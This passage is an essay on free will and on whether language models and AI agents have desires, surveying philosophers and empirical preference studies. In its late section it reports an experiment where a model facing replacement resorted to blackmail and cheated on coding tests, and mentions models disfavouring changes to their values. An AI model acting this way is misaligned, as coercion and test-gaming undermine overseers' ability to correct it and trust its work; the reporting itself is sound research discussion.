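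Searle admitted that he didn't know how the gap fits into the brain. One possibility is that each state of the brain is enough to produce the next, and the gap is only an experience. He found this hard to believe, because people would then have evolved an elaborate and resource-intensive way of making conscious decisions that made no difference. The other possibility, which he also found unattractive, is that the brain itself isn't fully determined and quantum physics somehow leaves room for conscious choice.

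His description of deliberation is accurate, and most people will recognise it. But it may show little about what causes decisions, because introspection may not reveal the causes. The voter believes that she acted only on the schools policy, but she could be wrong. Someone who can't see what is about to settle her decision would feel as if nothing settles it.

### Determined computers

The mathematician Alan Turing took this possibility seriously in his BBC radio talk *Can digital computers think?* (May 1951). He explained that a digital computer can imitate any other calculating machine if someone programs it to work out what that machine would do. If brains are machines of this kind, a big and fast enough computer can be programmed to behave like a brain. The argument assumes that a brain's behaviour can in principle be predicted by calculation, and Turing mentioned that the physicist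 Arthur Eddington had denied this because of quantum mechanics.

Turing saw free will as a remaining difficulty for the idea that a computer could imitate a brain. Behaving like a brain seems to involve free will, but a programmed computer's behaviour is completely determined. He thought the feeling of free will might be an illusion, or people might really have free will although nothing in their behaviour reveals it. In the second case, even a machine that imitated a brain perfectly would be "a mere sham". He didn't know how anyone could decide between the two.

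In *Can Digital Computers Think?* Turing asked how a machine could at least appear to have free will. He suggested that its behaviour could depend on something like a roulette wheel or a supply of radium. He thought even this was unnecessary, since it is easy to design a machine whose behaviour looks random to anyone who doesn't know how it works. But he said that a random element wouldn't solve the main problem of getting the machine to think.

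Turing never said what he meant by free will, and his two options, that it is an illusion or that it is real but can't be detected from behaviour, cover every possibility only on some definitions. If Frankfurt is right, free will is real and shows in behaviour, for example when a smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes succeeds. It would not matter whether the process that led to this success was determined.

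### Deliberation takes time

The computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum have explained why even a deterministic machine would feel free. In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (2022), they describe a robot whose brain is a "Conscious Turing Machine". Many specialised processors work in parallel in its long-term memory. At every tick of a clock, each processor submits a small piece of information, such as a question or a suggestion, to a competition. The winning piece enters a tiny short-term memory, which broadcasts it to all the processors. In the Blums' model, these broadcasts are the machine's conscious thoughts.

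Suppose the machine is playing chess. It broadcasts the question of which move to make, then a move that one processor suggests, then a problem that another predicts would follow. Most of the work happens inside the processors and never reaches the short-term memory. If someone asks the machine how it decided, it can report only the broadcasts, so some of its decisions will seem to it to come from nowhere. Its next move is already determined, but it has to do the computation to find out what the move is, and that takes time. Until it finishes, it knows that it has several options and will take whichever it judges best.

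This would explain much of what Searle described, including the impression that the reasons leave open what one will do. The physicist Seth Lloyd traced that impression to being unable to predict one's own decisions, but the Blums think it comes from recognising that one has options and must keep deliberating to choose among them.

They define free will as the ability to violate physics, so nobody has it. They define the feeling of free will as the sequence of conscious thoughts during deliberation, and the exercise of free will as choosing, from two or more options, the one believed to have the greatest utility. Any animal or machine with the right kind of brain can make such a choice.

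The third definition restates the cost-benefit account. But it is strange to say that machines can exercise something that nothing has. Blum and Blum also claim that a robot whose actions are determined can rightly believe it has free will, but that belief would be false on their first definition and correct only if it is about the exercise of free will.

The third definition also has trouble with weakness of will. When Anna takes the £50 on the day, she chooses what she values most at that moment, so she exercises free will perfectly while breaking her resolution. So does an addict who takes his next dose because he thinks it is worth more than anything else. The Blums count a decision as autonomous even if the alternative is pain or death, but not if an outside operator controls the outcome, for instance through a processor whose contributions always win the competition. An overwhelming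 craving is a little like such a processor, but it is the addict's own.

### Three conditions

The philosopher Christian List sets the bar somewhere between violating physics and picking the highest score. According to List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, a system has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency.** It acts in pursuit of goals, on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
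- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

He bases these on distinctions that judges make without asking whether the defendant could have broken the laws of nature, such as the distinction between a planned crime and harm done by a sleepwalker.

The third condition has a precise meaning. Anna's intention to vote yes is what makes her arm go up if she would not have raised it without the intention and would still have raised it with the same intention in slightly different circumstances. The exact state of her neurons fails the first half of this test, because she would have raised her arm even if a few thousand neurons had fired differently.

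The second condition looks impossible for a computer that runs a deterministic program. List replies that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose the delivery robot is at the fork, with a parcel on board and its battery about half full. A complete description of the voltages in its circuits allows only one next step, but the rougher description just given allows two, because the robot goes left in some of the situations that fit it and right in others. According to List, agents and choices exist only at the rougher level, so one should look for alternatives there.

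A coin has alternatives in this sense too, since "someone tossed it" is compatible with both heads and tails. But it has no goals, so it fails the first condition. An opponent will say that the robot's alternatives are no more real than the coin's, and that a rough description leaves the future open only because it omits the details that determine what happens. List can answer that the same is true of every description of people as making choices, and that economics and history need such descriptions.

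To find out whether a system meets the conditions, List asks whether we have good explanatory reasons to view it as a choosing agent. He treats such reasons as evidence of free will, not as what free will consists in, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. A system can be predictable and still have free will. List dislikes alcohol and reliably orders something else in restaurants, but each time he could have ordered wine. A system also doesn't need to be conscious or to act without prompting. A machine that waits for instructions is like a hibernating animal, whose agency is temporarily dormant.

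List doesn't want to grant free will to thermostats or chess computers, because one can describe a chess computer without mentioning goals, as a device that maps each position to a next move. This is his least convincing step. Nobody could write that map out, and a player facing the machine does far better by assuming that it is trying to win. Daniel Dennett, whose work inspired List's approach, used a chess computer as a main example of a system that people have to treat as having beliefs and desires. List must either exclude the delivery robot along with the chess computer or accept that free will is common and requires fairly little.

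List says that people who act from compulsion fail his conditions, but the unwilling addict meets them. He pursues a goal, could do something else under the rough description, and takes the drug because he desires it. He wouldn't take it without the desire, and with the desire he would take it in many similar circumstances. To exclude him, List would have to say that the wrong desire is in control, which seems to require Frankfurt's or Watson's account.

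### Two language agents

The Finnish philosopher Frank Martela applied List's conditions to two systems in a 2025 paper, according to its abstract in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*: Voyager, a language agent that plays the video game Minecraft, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone with abilities like those of today's unmanned aircraft.

Voyager prompts a language model to propose a task that suits its situation, such as making a stone pickaxe, and then to write a short program to carry it out. If the program fails, Voyager feeds the error message back and tries again. It stores programs that work and reuses them in harder tasks. Martela argues that the only workable way to explain this behaviour is to assume that Voyager has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. He concludes that it has functional free will, meaning that an observer has to assume free will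 to understand and predict what it does. He doesn't claim that it is conscious, or that it has what he calls physical free will, in which intentions would alter physical chains of causes.

The argument is stronger for Voyager than for a chess computer, because no simple rule predicts which tool Voyager will make next. The argument shows little about Spitenik beyond what Martela wrote into the story. Voyager's designers instructed it to discover as many different things as possible. It picks its own tasks but doesn't evaluate whether discovering things is worthwhile, so Frankfurt would presumably call it a wanton. This is no objection to Martela, since none of List's conditions requires that evaluation.

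List accepts most of this but rejects the contrast between functional and physical free will, because it makes the functional kind sound second-rate. He thinks there is only one kind of free will, and that it is a property of agents rather than of the atoms that make them up.

Martela expects his conclusion to matter for blame. In an interview with ZME Science, he compared an AI drone to a dog that attacks a child. People scold and train the dog, but its owner is still responsible. He thinks the developer is likewise mainly responsible for the drone. In Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he adds that developers who tell a system how to behave also pass on their own moral convictions.

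### If the past settles everything

Incompatibilists hold that nobody has free will if determinism is true. Peter van Inwagen argues for this roughly as follows. If determinism is true, the laws of nature and the state of the world before Anna was born together imply that she eats chocolate tonight. She has no control over the laws or over the distant past. So she has no control over what follows from them, including whether she eats the chocolate.

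The argument is easy to follow when applied to a robot, because an engineer can print out the program. But it applies equally to Anna if her brain is deterministic, so it separates machines from people only if people are exempt. Some incompatibilists believe that undetermined events in the brain exempt people. They then have to explain how such an event differs from a spin of Turing's roulette wheel, which a computer could also have.

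According to a survey that List cites, almost 60 per cent of professional philosophers are compatibilists, who think that free will and determinism can go together. The two sides often agree about every step in the brain or the program and disagree about which ability deserves the name:

| What free will requires | The delivery robot | Anna, if determinism is true |
|---|---|---|
| Violating physics (the Blums) | No | No |
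| Choosing what one believes best (the Blums' "exercise") | Yes, with the right kind of brain | Yes |
| Goals, alternatives and control (List) | Probably not, since simpler explanations work | Yes |
| Being moved by the desires one wants to be moved by (Frankfurt) | No | Often |
| Control that the past and the laws don't settle (van Inwagen) | No | No |

The middle rows are the only ones where the robot and Anna get different answers or where a better robot could match her. In those rows the answer depends on what the robot can do, which engineers can change. In the first and last rows, neither adding to the program nor teaching Anna anything would help.

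### A goal the learner can't reject

In the 2026 talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada, who works in philosophy and psychiatry at the University of Michigan, set out an argument against responsibility that doesn't rely on determinism or the distant past. It starts from the reward function, the rule that sets how much reward each outcome brings. A learner needs a reward function before it can learn anything.

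Suppose an agent's reward function gives 10 points for cheese and nothing for grapes. The agent might get grapes by accident, or because it is wrong about where an action leads. But if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no errors, it will always choose the cheese. If the cheese is replaced with something bad and the grapes with something good, the agent can't knowingly and competently choose the good.

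It also can't learn to want something better, because it learns by the standard its reward function sets. Experience can change its estimates of which actions bring reward, but not what counts as reward. Sripada concludes that such an agent isn't truly responsible for the bad things it does.

He considers several ways to rescue it. Putting the agent in a richer world doesn't change its reward function. Randomness makes the agent less predictable but not freer. Engineers could add a higher-order reward function that selects among ordinary ones, but that function would also be fixed in advance. They could also make the target purely formal, such as "do whatever morality requires", and let the agent reason about what that is. But an agent that started with "do whatever your selfish interests require" could follow a moral argument to the end and find that the conclusion didn't motivate it.

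People acquire final aims they weren't born with, such as wanting the Detroit Lions to win. According to Sripada, a child starts with a tendency to find certain things rewarding, including the company of his father and friends and displays of athletic skill, and comes to attach this reward to the team, while the underlying tendency stays the same. His argument also applies to people if they are reinforcement learners, which he thinks is plausible but calls an open empirical question.

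Much here depends on what "can't" means. Martin Luther is supposed to have said that he could do no other than stand by his criticism of the Church. List thinks he could have done otherwise, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do. One could say the same of the cheese-lover, since only its preference for cheese stops it from taking the grapes.

Sripada will answer that Luther might have come to hold other values, whereas the agent's values are immutable. But the change would have to be rational, and for that the agent would need some other standard by which to judge the old aim, as the surgeon does when he gives up his ambition. The same question then arises about that standard. This is Watson's regress again, and it threatens any agent that has reasons for its aims, whatever its architecture. It also brings Sripada close to an argument he had hoped to do without,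 Galen Strawson's argument that to be responsible for an action one must be responsible for the desires behind it.

The argument also fits an ideal learner better than many real ones. After training, a network often acts without using any reward signal, and it may have picked up an aim that its trainers never rewarded, like the program that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. That program pursued its acquired aim competently, even though its behavior was a mistake by the standard of the reward function. This doesn't make it responsible, because its aim still came from a process it didn't control, but it does mean that a fixed reward function doesn't determine everything a trained system can competently do.

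Sripada's conclusion is about deserving praise and blame. List could accept it without changing his account of free will, because he holds that moral responsibility also requires the capacity to think in moral terms, which most animals lack. Martela's reason for blaming a drone is to correct its behaviour, and that doesn't depend on whether the drone could have chosen its aims, just as training a dog doesn't depend on whether the dog chose to like meat.

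## Whether today's AI systems want anything

Engineers can identify the delivery robot's goal by reading its program, but they can't do this with a language model. Its trainers adjusted billions of numbers until the output was good enough, and none of those numbers can be read as a goal. To judge whether such a system wants anything, researchers have to rely on its behavior and what they can measure inside it.

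### The intentional stance

Daniel Dennett thought that behaviour could be enough for a system to count as wanting something. He described three ways to predict what a thing will do. The first is to apply the laws of physics to its parts. The second is to assume that it will work as its makers intended, as people do when they set an alarm clock without knowing anything about its circuits. The third, which he called the intentional stance, is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. People take this stance towards a chess computer when they assume that it is trying to win.

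Interpretationism holds that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. Dennett held that any system whose behaviour we can predict well in this way is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*).

Dennett defended this view with a story about Martians who can predict people by calculating the path of every atom. Mrs Gardner's husband phones to say that he is bringing his boss home for dinner, and she asks him to pick up some wine. Any human who overhears her will expect two people to arrive in a car, one of them with a bottle. The Martian needs an enormous calculation to make the same prediction, so the human's success will look like magic to him. Dennett concluded that beliefs and desires pick out a real pattern in what people do that the Martian misses.

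An obvious problem is that the theory seems to give a thermostat a desire, since the thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room to be at 20 degrees and believed it was at 18. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, who raise the problem for thermometers, answer that attributing beliefs and desires has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact does. Describing the thermostat as a switch that closes below 20 degrees explains its behaviour just as well. Dennett himself saw no sharp boundary between systems that have beliefs and systems that don't. He thought that a thermostat given more senses and more ways of heating the house would gradually come to have more definite beliefs.

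Interpretationists hold that if describing a system as if it wants something works well enough, the system does want it. This is hard to accept in the case of Block's machine, which takes its replies from a stored list of conversations but talks exactly like something that longs for a holiday. Interpretationists can exclude the machine by adding a condition about how the behaviour is produced, but they then have to look inside the system.

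### Reaching a target despite obstacles

In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, proposed defining wanting without reference to inner states. In what he called the behaviourist sense, a system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He borrowed an example from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody thinks a blender wants to blend apples, but people might think so if it threw out the oranges someone had put in and went to the larder for apples.

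Language models at that time were bad at long tasks and showed little sign of wanting anything. Soares thought these were more or less the same fact. Long tasks bring surprises, and a system that wandered off towards something new at each one would never finish. He therefore expected systems that could complete such tasks to behave as if they wanted things, though not necessarily the things their makers had trained them to pursue.

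The AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that being good at finding ways to get X is different from wanting X. Suppose a language model plans the delivery robot's route to Anna's house and finds a detour whenever a road is closed. If its user types in Tom's address instead, it will plan that route just as well. By Soares's definition, it wanted to reach Anna's house and now wants to reach Tom's. Christiano argued that arguments about dangerous AI depend on a goal that people can't change by typing something else, and that the word "want" was being used for both cases. Another critic pointed out that a chess program will counter any move but do nothing to stop someone from turning over the board.

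One reply is to look at the whole system. A program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step towards Anna's house keeps to that target, even if the model itself would help with any other target.

Soares and Christiano can each cite later AI systems in support of their views. Goldstein and Levinstein's *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) describes agents that write software by breaking a large objective into smaller ones, working across many files, running tests and trying again when a plan fails. This behavior counts as wanting in Soares's sense, but the objective still comes from the user's prompt, as Christiano would expect.

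In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares ask whether the chess program Stockfish wants to win, and answer, "That's between you and your dictionary." Justin Smith-Ruiu, writing in The Hinternet, accuses them of retreating. He says people who used to predict that machines would develop malign intentions now insist that it makes no difference whether they do, although much of the book's argument still assumes that they do. He replies that whether AI really wants things "matters predictively".

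The chess program partly supports Smith-Ruiu. Someone who believed that Stockfish wanted to win, as a human player does, would expect it to object when an opponent quietly removed its queen from the board, and would be wrong. But Soares's definition also leads to the right prediction, since Stockfish overcomes obstacles only within the rules of the game. To show that real wanting matters to prediction, Smith-Ruiu would need two systems that overcome the same obstacles in the same circumstances and still differ in what they do next. If such systems never differed, the distinction between real wanting and overcoming obstacles might matter morally, but it would not help anyone predict their behavior.

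### Fitting utilities to a model's answers

Applying Soares's definition requires knowing which outcomes a system tends towards. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed the models two descriptions at a time and asked which state the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, because models sometimes favour whichever option comes first.

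The answers vary, so a model may prefer the parrot in only 79 of 100 trials. To turn such frequencies into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a method that goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone in the 1920s. It assumes that the utility of each outcome fluctuates around an average, μ, with a spread, σ, and that the model picks whichever outcome has the higher utility at that moment. If the fluctuations follow the familiar bell curve, the chance of choosing x over y is

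P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Say the parrot has an average of 1.0 and a spread of 0.6, and an umbrella has an average of 0.2 and a spread of 0.8. The difference is 0.8 and the combined spread is 1, so the model should choose the parrot about 79 per cent of the time. A computer searches for the averages and spreads that come closest to all the observed frequencies.

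No set of utilities can fit answers that break transitivity, such as preferring the parrot to the umbrella, the umbrella to a teapot and the teapot to the parrot. Random answers would form a cycle like this in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models' answers did so in less than 1 per cent. Larger models were also more decisive, and fitted utilities predicted their answers more accurately.

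The regularity that Mazeika and colleagues found is real. They fixed their 500 outcomes beforehand, unlike the theorist who described the broken robot's outcomes after the fact, and 1,000 numbers summarise preferences over almost 125,000 possible pairs.

Consistency doesn't make a preference a desire, since a program that always chose the description that came first in the alphabet would be consistent too. But the models' rankings evidently depend on what the descriptions mean. Larger models valued a gamble at close to the average utility of its outcomes, even when they had to work out the odds themselves, as with an election. They also valued means to an end. The researchers invented 20 situations in which one starting point was more likely than another to lead to a good result. If the good result is worth 10 and the bad one nothing, a start with a 70 per cent chance of success should be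 worth 7 and one with 20 per cent should be worth 2. The larger a model was, the closer its utilities came to this pattern, and the pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the realistic odds with unrealistic ones.

The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple formula, and in large models this worked almost as well as fitting them directly to the models' answers. Hayden and Niv warned that neurons whose activity varies with value may not produce the choice, and the same caution applies to these models.

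### From stated preferences to action

Consistent answers could come from knowledge of what people prefer. Someone who knew how most people rank parrots, umbrellas and elections could fill in the questionnaire without consulting her own wishes. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of large models from different developers resemble one another, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the reason. This makes it more likely that the rankings originally came from people, but it doesn't settle whether the models now have those preferences themselves.

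A better test is whether the preferences guide anything else. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which one painting they would save from a fire at a Boston museum. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. That is far above chance if there are many paintings, but the utilities leave many answers unexplained, and the models were only writing about what they would do.

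In 2025 Valen Tagliabue and Leonard Dung compared what language models said they preferred with what they did when they could move around a virtual environment and choose topics of conversation. The two generally agreed, though more clearly for some models than for others. The models' answers to questions about wellbeing were inconsistent when the researchers reworded the questions. These results are better evidence that models have stable preferences about conversation than that they have a detailed ranking of everything.

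The method is least trustworthy where it has produced its most alarming results. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although the same model may deny any such preference if someone asks it directly. They assumed that the utility of saving N lives from a country is

U(N) = a × ln(N) + b

where ln is the natural logarithm and a and b are fitted numbers. Because the logarithm rises so slowly, a small difference in utility corresponds to a large difference in lives. If a were 0.3 for both countries, an exchange rate of ten to one would need a gap of only 0.69. With a combined spread of 1, this means that the model picks the Japanese life over the American one about three times in four. Such a lean would be a troubling bias in a system that advised hospitals, but "trades ten lives for one" makes it sound like a settled policy.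 The questions also gave the model no way to say that the lives were equal. If it always answers "A" because it has no preference, the two orders cancel out, but a weak habit triggered by a country's name does not cancel.

Two other results bear on whether AI systems have a will. GPT-4o discounted delayed money along a hyperbola, the curve Ainslie uses to explain temptation in people. Larger models generally fitted that curve better than smaller ones, though the researchers left out models whose answers gave no consistent curve. Larger models also gave lower utility to futures in which their own strong preferences had been reversed. This resembles in form what Frankfurt calls a second-order desire, a preference about which preferences to have. Mazeika and colleagues note that this result does not show that current models resist attempts to change their values.

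### Sharing money

Economists have measured preferences with games in which one player divides a sum of money. In the dictator game the other player has to accept the division. In the ultimatum game she can refuse, and then neither gets anything. A standard formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt gives a player's utility as

U = own share − α × (amount by which she is behind) − β × (amount by which she is ahead)

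*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a β of about 0.542 for Google's model Gemma, which means its utility falls by about 0.542 for each pound it has more than the other player. Suppose Gemma has £10 to divide and the other player can't refuse. Keeping everything gives a utility of 10 − 5.42, or 4.58, and an equal split gives 5, so Gemma shares equally. A player with a β below 0.5 would keep everything. People usually mind being behind more than being ahead, but Gemma showed the opposite pattern and accepted any offer above zero.

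Other models show the same tendency. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), versions of GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen gave away more than people do in the dictator game, and all except DeepSeek accepted less than people do in the ultimatum game. But the four models tested differed considerably from one another. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023), since extended to newer models, describes similar differences. Llama 3 70B made rather selfish choices, while GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek gave more weight to the total that both players received. Each model's choices were consistent across games.

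In their 2025 paper *What Do LLMs Want?*, Thomas Cook of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City and his colleagues tested how firmly language models prefer to split money equally. Most models favoured equal splits, more strongly than people do in comparable experiments. This is weak evidence of generosity, because none of the models had any use for the money, and an assistant whose training rewarded politeness may simply write what a considerate person would. When the researchers disguised the social setting of the same choice, the models moved towards taking the larger payoff. In a more complicated task about when to accept a job offer, some models' answers fitted no consistent set of preferences.

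A person who shares fairly with a stranger may also stop caring about fairness if the question looks like an arithmetic problem. But she has reasons outside the game to want money, so she gives up something she values when she shares it. No one has shown that the models value what they give up in these games.

### Stipulated pain and concepts of emotion

To test whether hermit crabs feel pain, biologists have given them small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs are slower to leave a preferred type of shell, which suggests they weigh the shock against the shell. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted this test to language models in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* The models played a simple game for points, but the researchers told them some choices would bring pain or pleasure of a stated intensity.

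Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each showed at least one trade-off. Most of their responses chose points up to a certain intensity of pain or pleasure, and above it most avoided the pain or sought the pleasure. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain whatever its intensity but usually preferred points to pleasure. All these models are now old, and the differences between them may come more from how their developers trained them to treat the subject of suffering than from anything like sensitivity.

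The crab gets an actual shock, whereas the models only received a sentence about pain. A reader deciding what a character in a story would do can weigh imaginary pain against imaginary points without suffering. The experiment shows that the models represent pain as something that counts against other goals more heavily the stronger it is, which is one part of what pain does in people.

In 2026 researchers at Anthropic had one of the company's models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. When they then offered the model pairs of activities, the patterns for pleasant emotions were more active as it read about the activities it went on to choose. When the researchers artificially strengthened one of these patterns while the model read an option, the model became more likely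 to choose that option.

The patterns affected the model's behavior as well as its stated preferences. In a fictional office, the model learned that someone was about to replace it. Strengthening the pattern for desperation made it more likely to use blackmail, and strengthening the one for calm made it less likely. Strengthening the desperation pattern also made the model cheat more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly, sometimes while its written reasoning remained composed.

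This is stronger evidence than Marks and Vollberg's ratings, because Anthropic's researchers intervened in the network and changed what it did. Their result is fairly close to the role of valence in Carruthers's account of human decisions, though Anthropic doesn't claim that its model feels anything. The network learned these patterns mainly from human writing, and it also uses them when it describes other characters' feelings. Something that works like valence can affect a model's choices, but it may do so by shaping the kind of character whose next words the model is producing.

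### For and against desires

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think some existing systems already have beliefs and desires. Their main example comes from Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each inhabitant is a language agent. The program keeps a file of the agent's observations in ordinary English and uses a language model to pick out the important ones and draw general conclusions. The model then writes a plan for the day, which can change as things happen.

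The description of one agent included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent went round the town inviting people, asked what they would like to do at the party, and worked their suggestions into its plans. The goal makes sense of what an observer would otherwise see as a long series of unrelated conversations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the agent wanted the party on any theory that defines desire by dispositions to act, and on interpretationism too. They add that the agent's goals affect which new observations it attends to, an effect some philosophers regard as part of desire.

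On this account, the desire is a sentence in a file. McDermott's renaming test made no difference to the delivery robot, but this system is unusual in that replacing the sentence about the party with G0034 would stop the party from taking place. This is because the language model responds to the sentence's meaning. The sentence therefore has some of the effects that a desire has in a person, though a note on a fridge, which doesn't want anything, can also lead people to organise a party.

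They regard theories that tie desire to pleasure as the exception. If wanting something requires being disposed to enjoy it, and no AI system is conscious, then no AI system wants anything. They find this link between desire and pleasure implausible because someone could act from duty without pleasure, though Smithies has an answer to that case. They also argue that if advanced aliens made contact, people could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. This case is harder for Smithies, but he could reply that people would only be assuming that such complicated creatures have feelings.

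Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, go further and apply the conclusion to ChatGPT. They start from ordinary observations, such as that it answers questions and makes suggestions. They then argue that mental capacities come as a connected network, so that something that answers a question must understand it, and something that does both must have beliefs and aims. They reject the reply that ChatGPT "just" predicts words, on the grounds that a true description of a mechanism at one level doesn't rule out a mind at another. They also answer the objection that there can be no desire without pleasure. Cappelen evidently means this literally, because Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite the book in *AI Survival Stories* in explaining that at least one of them takes talk of AI goals at face value.

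The starting observation is the weak point, because much of what the critics dispute is whether ChatGPT answers questions or only produces text that serves as an answer. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) relies on the same everyday practice more modestly. It treats people's habit of describing language models in mental terms as a reason to accept those descriptions, as long as there is no overriding reason against them and the mental states described don't require too much. This allows us to attribute beliefs and desires to the models, if we understand these states undemandingly, but calls for more caution about consciousness. This seems a fair summary of what ordinary usage can support, but whether the models want anything still depends on how much wanting requires, and theories of desire disagree about that.

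In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) defend the idea that a language model passes on human writing, as a printing press does, and that even its new sentences can inherit their meaning from old ones. But a model can also invent a name for something new, and nobody has used that name before. If the model has beliefs, desires and intentions, it is easy to explain how the name got its meaning, and an interpretationist can say that the model has them without making any claim about consciousness. The example gives interpretationists a reason to attribute attitudes to the model, but someone who already doubts that it has any will look for another explanation of the name.

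Goldstein's later paper with Levinstein is more cautious than *AI Wellbeing*. Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence that language models represent the world internally. For example, a small model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, from which researchers could read the state of each square with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a desire also has to move its owner to act, and they conclude that whether language models have the right dispositions "remains genuinely open".

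Three reasons have been given for doubting that agents built on today's AI models want anything. The first is that users set the agents' goals, and the second is that the agents keep no lasting memory from one session to the next. The third comes from the philosopher Raphaël Millière, who has argued that training produces shallow tendencies that depend on the wording of a prompt, so an agent's apparent goals may not form a coherent set.

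Getting a goal from a user doesn't prevent a system from having it, just as a father's influence doesn't prevent his daughter from supporting his football team. Limited memory is also a weaker objection than it seems, because people with severe amnesia did want the things they forget wanting minutes later, and many agents now keep notes between sessions. The most serious difficulty is that an agent usually takes up a new goal as soon as it is given one, whereas the daughter would not switch teams because a stranger told her she was now a fan of the other side.

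By that standard, the best candidates for a model's own wants are the ones users find hard to remove. According to Anthropic's report on its Claude 4 models, quoted in Daily Nous (2025), Claude avoided tasks that could contribute to real harm and preferred creative, helpful and philosophical conversations across several kinds of experiment. A model that refuses to help with a weapon, however the user words the request, has a disposition that came from its trainers rather than the user.

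### A coding agent's capacities

Butlin's definition of an agent gives a more precise reason for treating newer systems differently from older ones. It requires a system to learn from how its outputs affect what happens next. A language model doesn't do this in its first phase of training. It predicts the next word of a human text, and the training method corrects the prediction and continues from the real word, so the prediction never affects the model's later input. The same is true of AlexNet when it sorts pictures.

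Developers now also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. Suppose a model has to repair a program and is rewarded only if the tests pass at the end. It learns to open the right file much as the delivery robot learned to value the bridge. By Butlin's definition, such training can make a model an agent, though a fairly minimal one, but the definition doesn't settle whether the model has desires.

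Chai and Railton write that most modern AI agents have components for reasoning, planning, memory, using tools and continual adaptation. Applying their list of seven capacities to an agent that writes software gives roughly this result:

| Capacity | In a current coding agent |
|---|---|
| Representing its surroundings, itself and its options | Present for files, tools and test results, partial for its own state |
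| Having goals and directing resources at them | Present for sub-goals, but users supply the final goal |
| Assigning expected values to options | Partial, since it can compare options in writing but often acts without doing so |
| Selecting and starting a behaviour | Present |
| Planning and self-monitoring | Present, though less reliable over long tasks |
| Learning from unexpected results | Partial, since it adapts during a task while the underlying network usually stays fixed |
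| Working without outside control | Partial, within the permissions that users give it |

This is a much fuller set than a robot vacuum cleaner has. The most important gap is in the second row. An agent whose test fails will revise its plan, and may abandon a sub-goal that proves pointless, but it doesn't normally decide that the user's program isn't worth writing and work on something else. Developers have little reason to want an agent that does, so the gap may reflect what customers pay for rather than a limit on what engineers could build.

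Chai and Railton add that more sophisticated agents also have affect, self-reflection and the ability to regulate themselves by norms. They deny that chatbots have affect, and describe chatbots' supportiveness as a shallow simulation. They also say that chatbots lack a unified self. If that is right, even someone who thinks there is wanting in these systems has to explain what is doing the wanting.

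### The model, the conversation or the character

In the game of twenty questions, one player thinks of an object and the others try to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan and his colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a chatbot can play the first role without settling on an object. It says it has thought of something and answers each question with yes or no. If the user gives up, it names an object that fits all its answers, but if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different object that also fits.

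Shanahan and his colleagues suggest that a chatbot is best understood as playing a role. The network has learned from human writing how all sorts of people talk, and it continues a conversation as a suitable character would. If it pleads with someone not to switch it off, it is playing a character who wants to survive. They don't find this very reassuring, because a character with access to email and a bank account could still do real damage.

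Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether a language model has reasons for what it writes, as people do when they answer a question because they want to help. He answers that it has one basic desire, to make good moves in what he calls the chat game. On his view, it doesn't want to inform anyone or get a parcel delivered, just as an actor playing Macbeth wants to give a good performance but doesn't want to be king of Scotland. This fits a chatbot that will argue for either side of a question. It fits less well with an agent that spends hours repairing a program and stops when the tests pass, because the agent's behaviour is easier to predict from the goal of a working program than from the goal of playing a conversational game.

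On the role-play view, there may also be no one behind the characters a model plays. An actor who plays Macbeth still has wants of his own, such as wanting dinner after the show. When the model stops playing Macbeth, it goes back to playing a helpful assistant, and it is hard to say what it would want if it were playing no one. A functionalist may then wonder why the assistant's wants should count as pretence if that character is always present and controls everything the system does.

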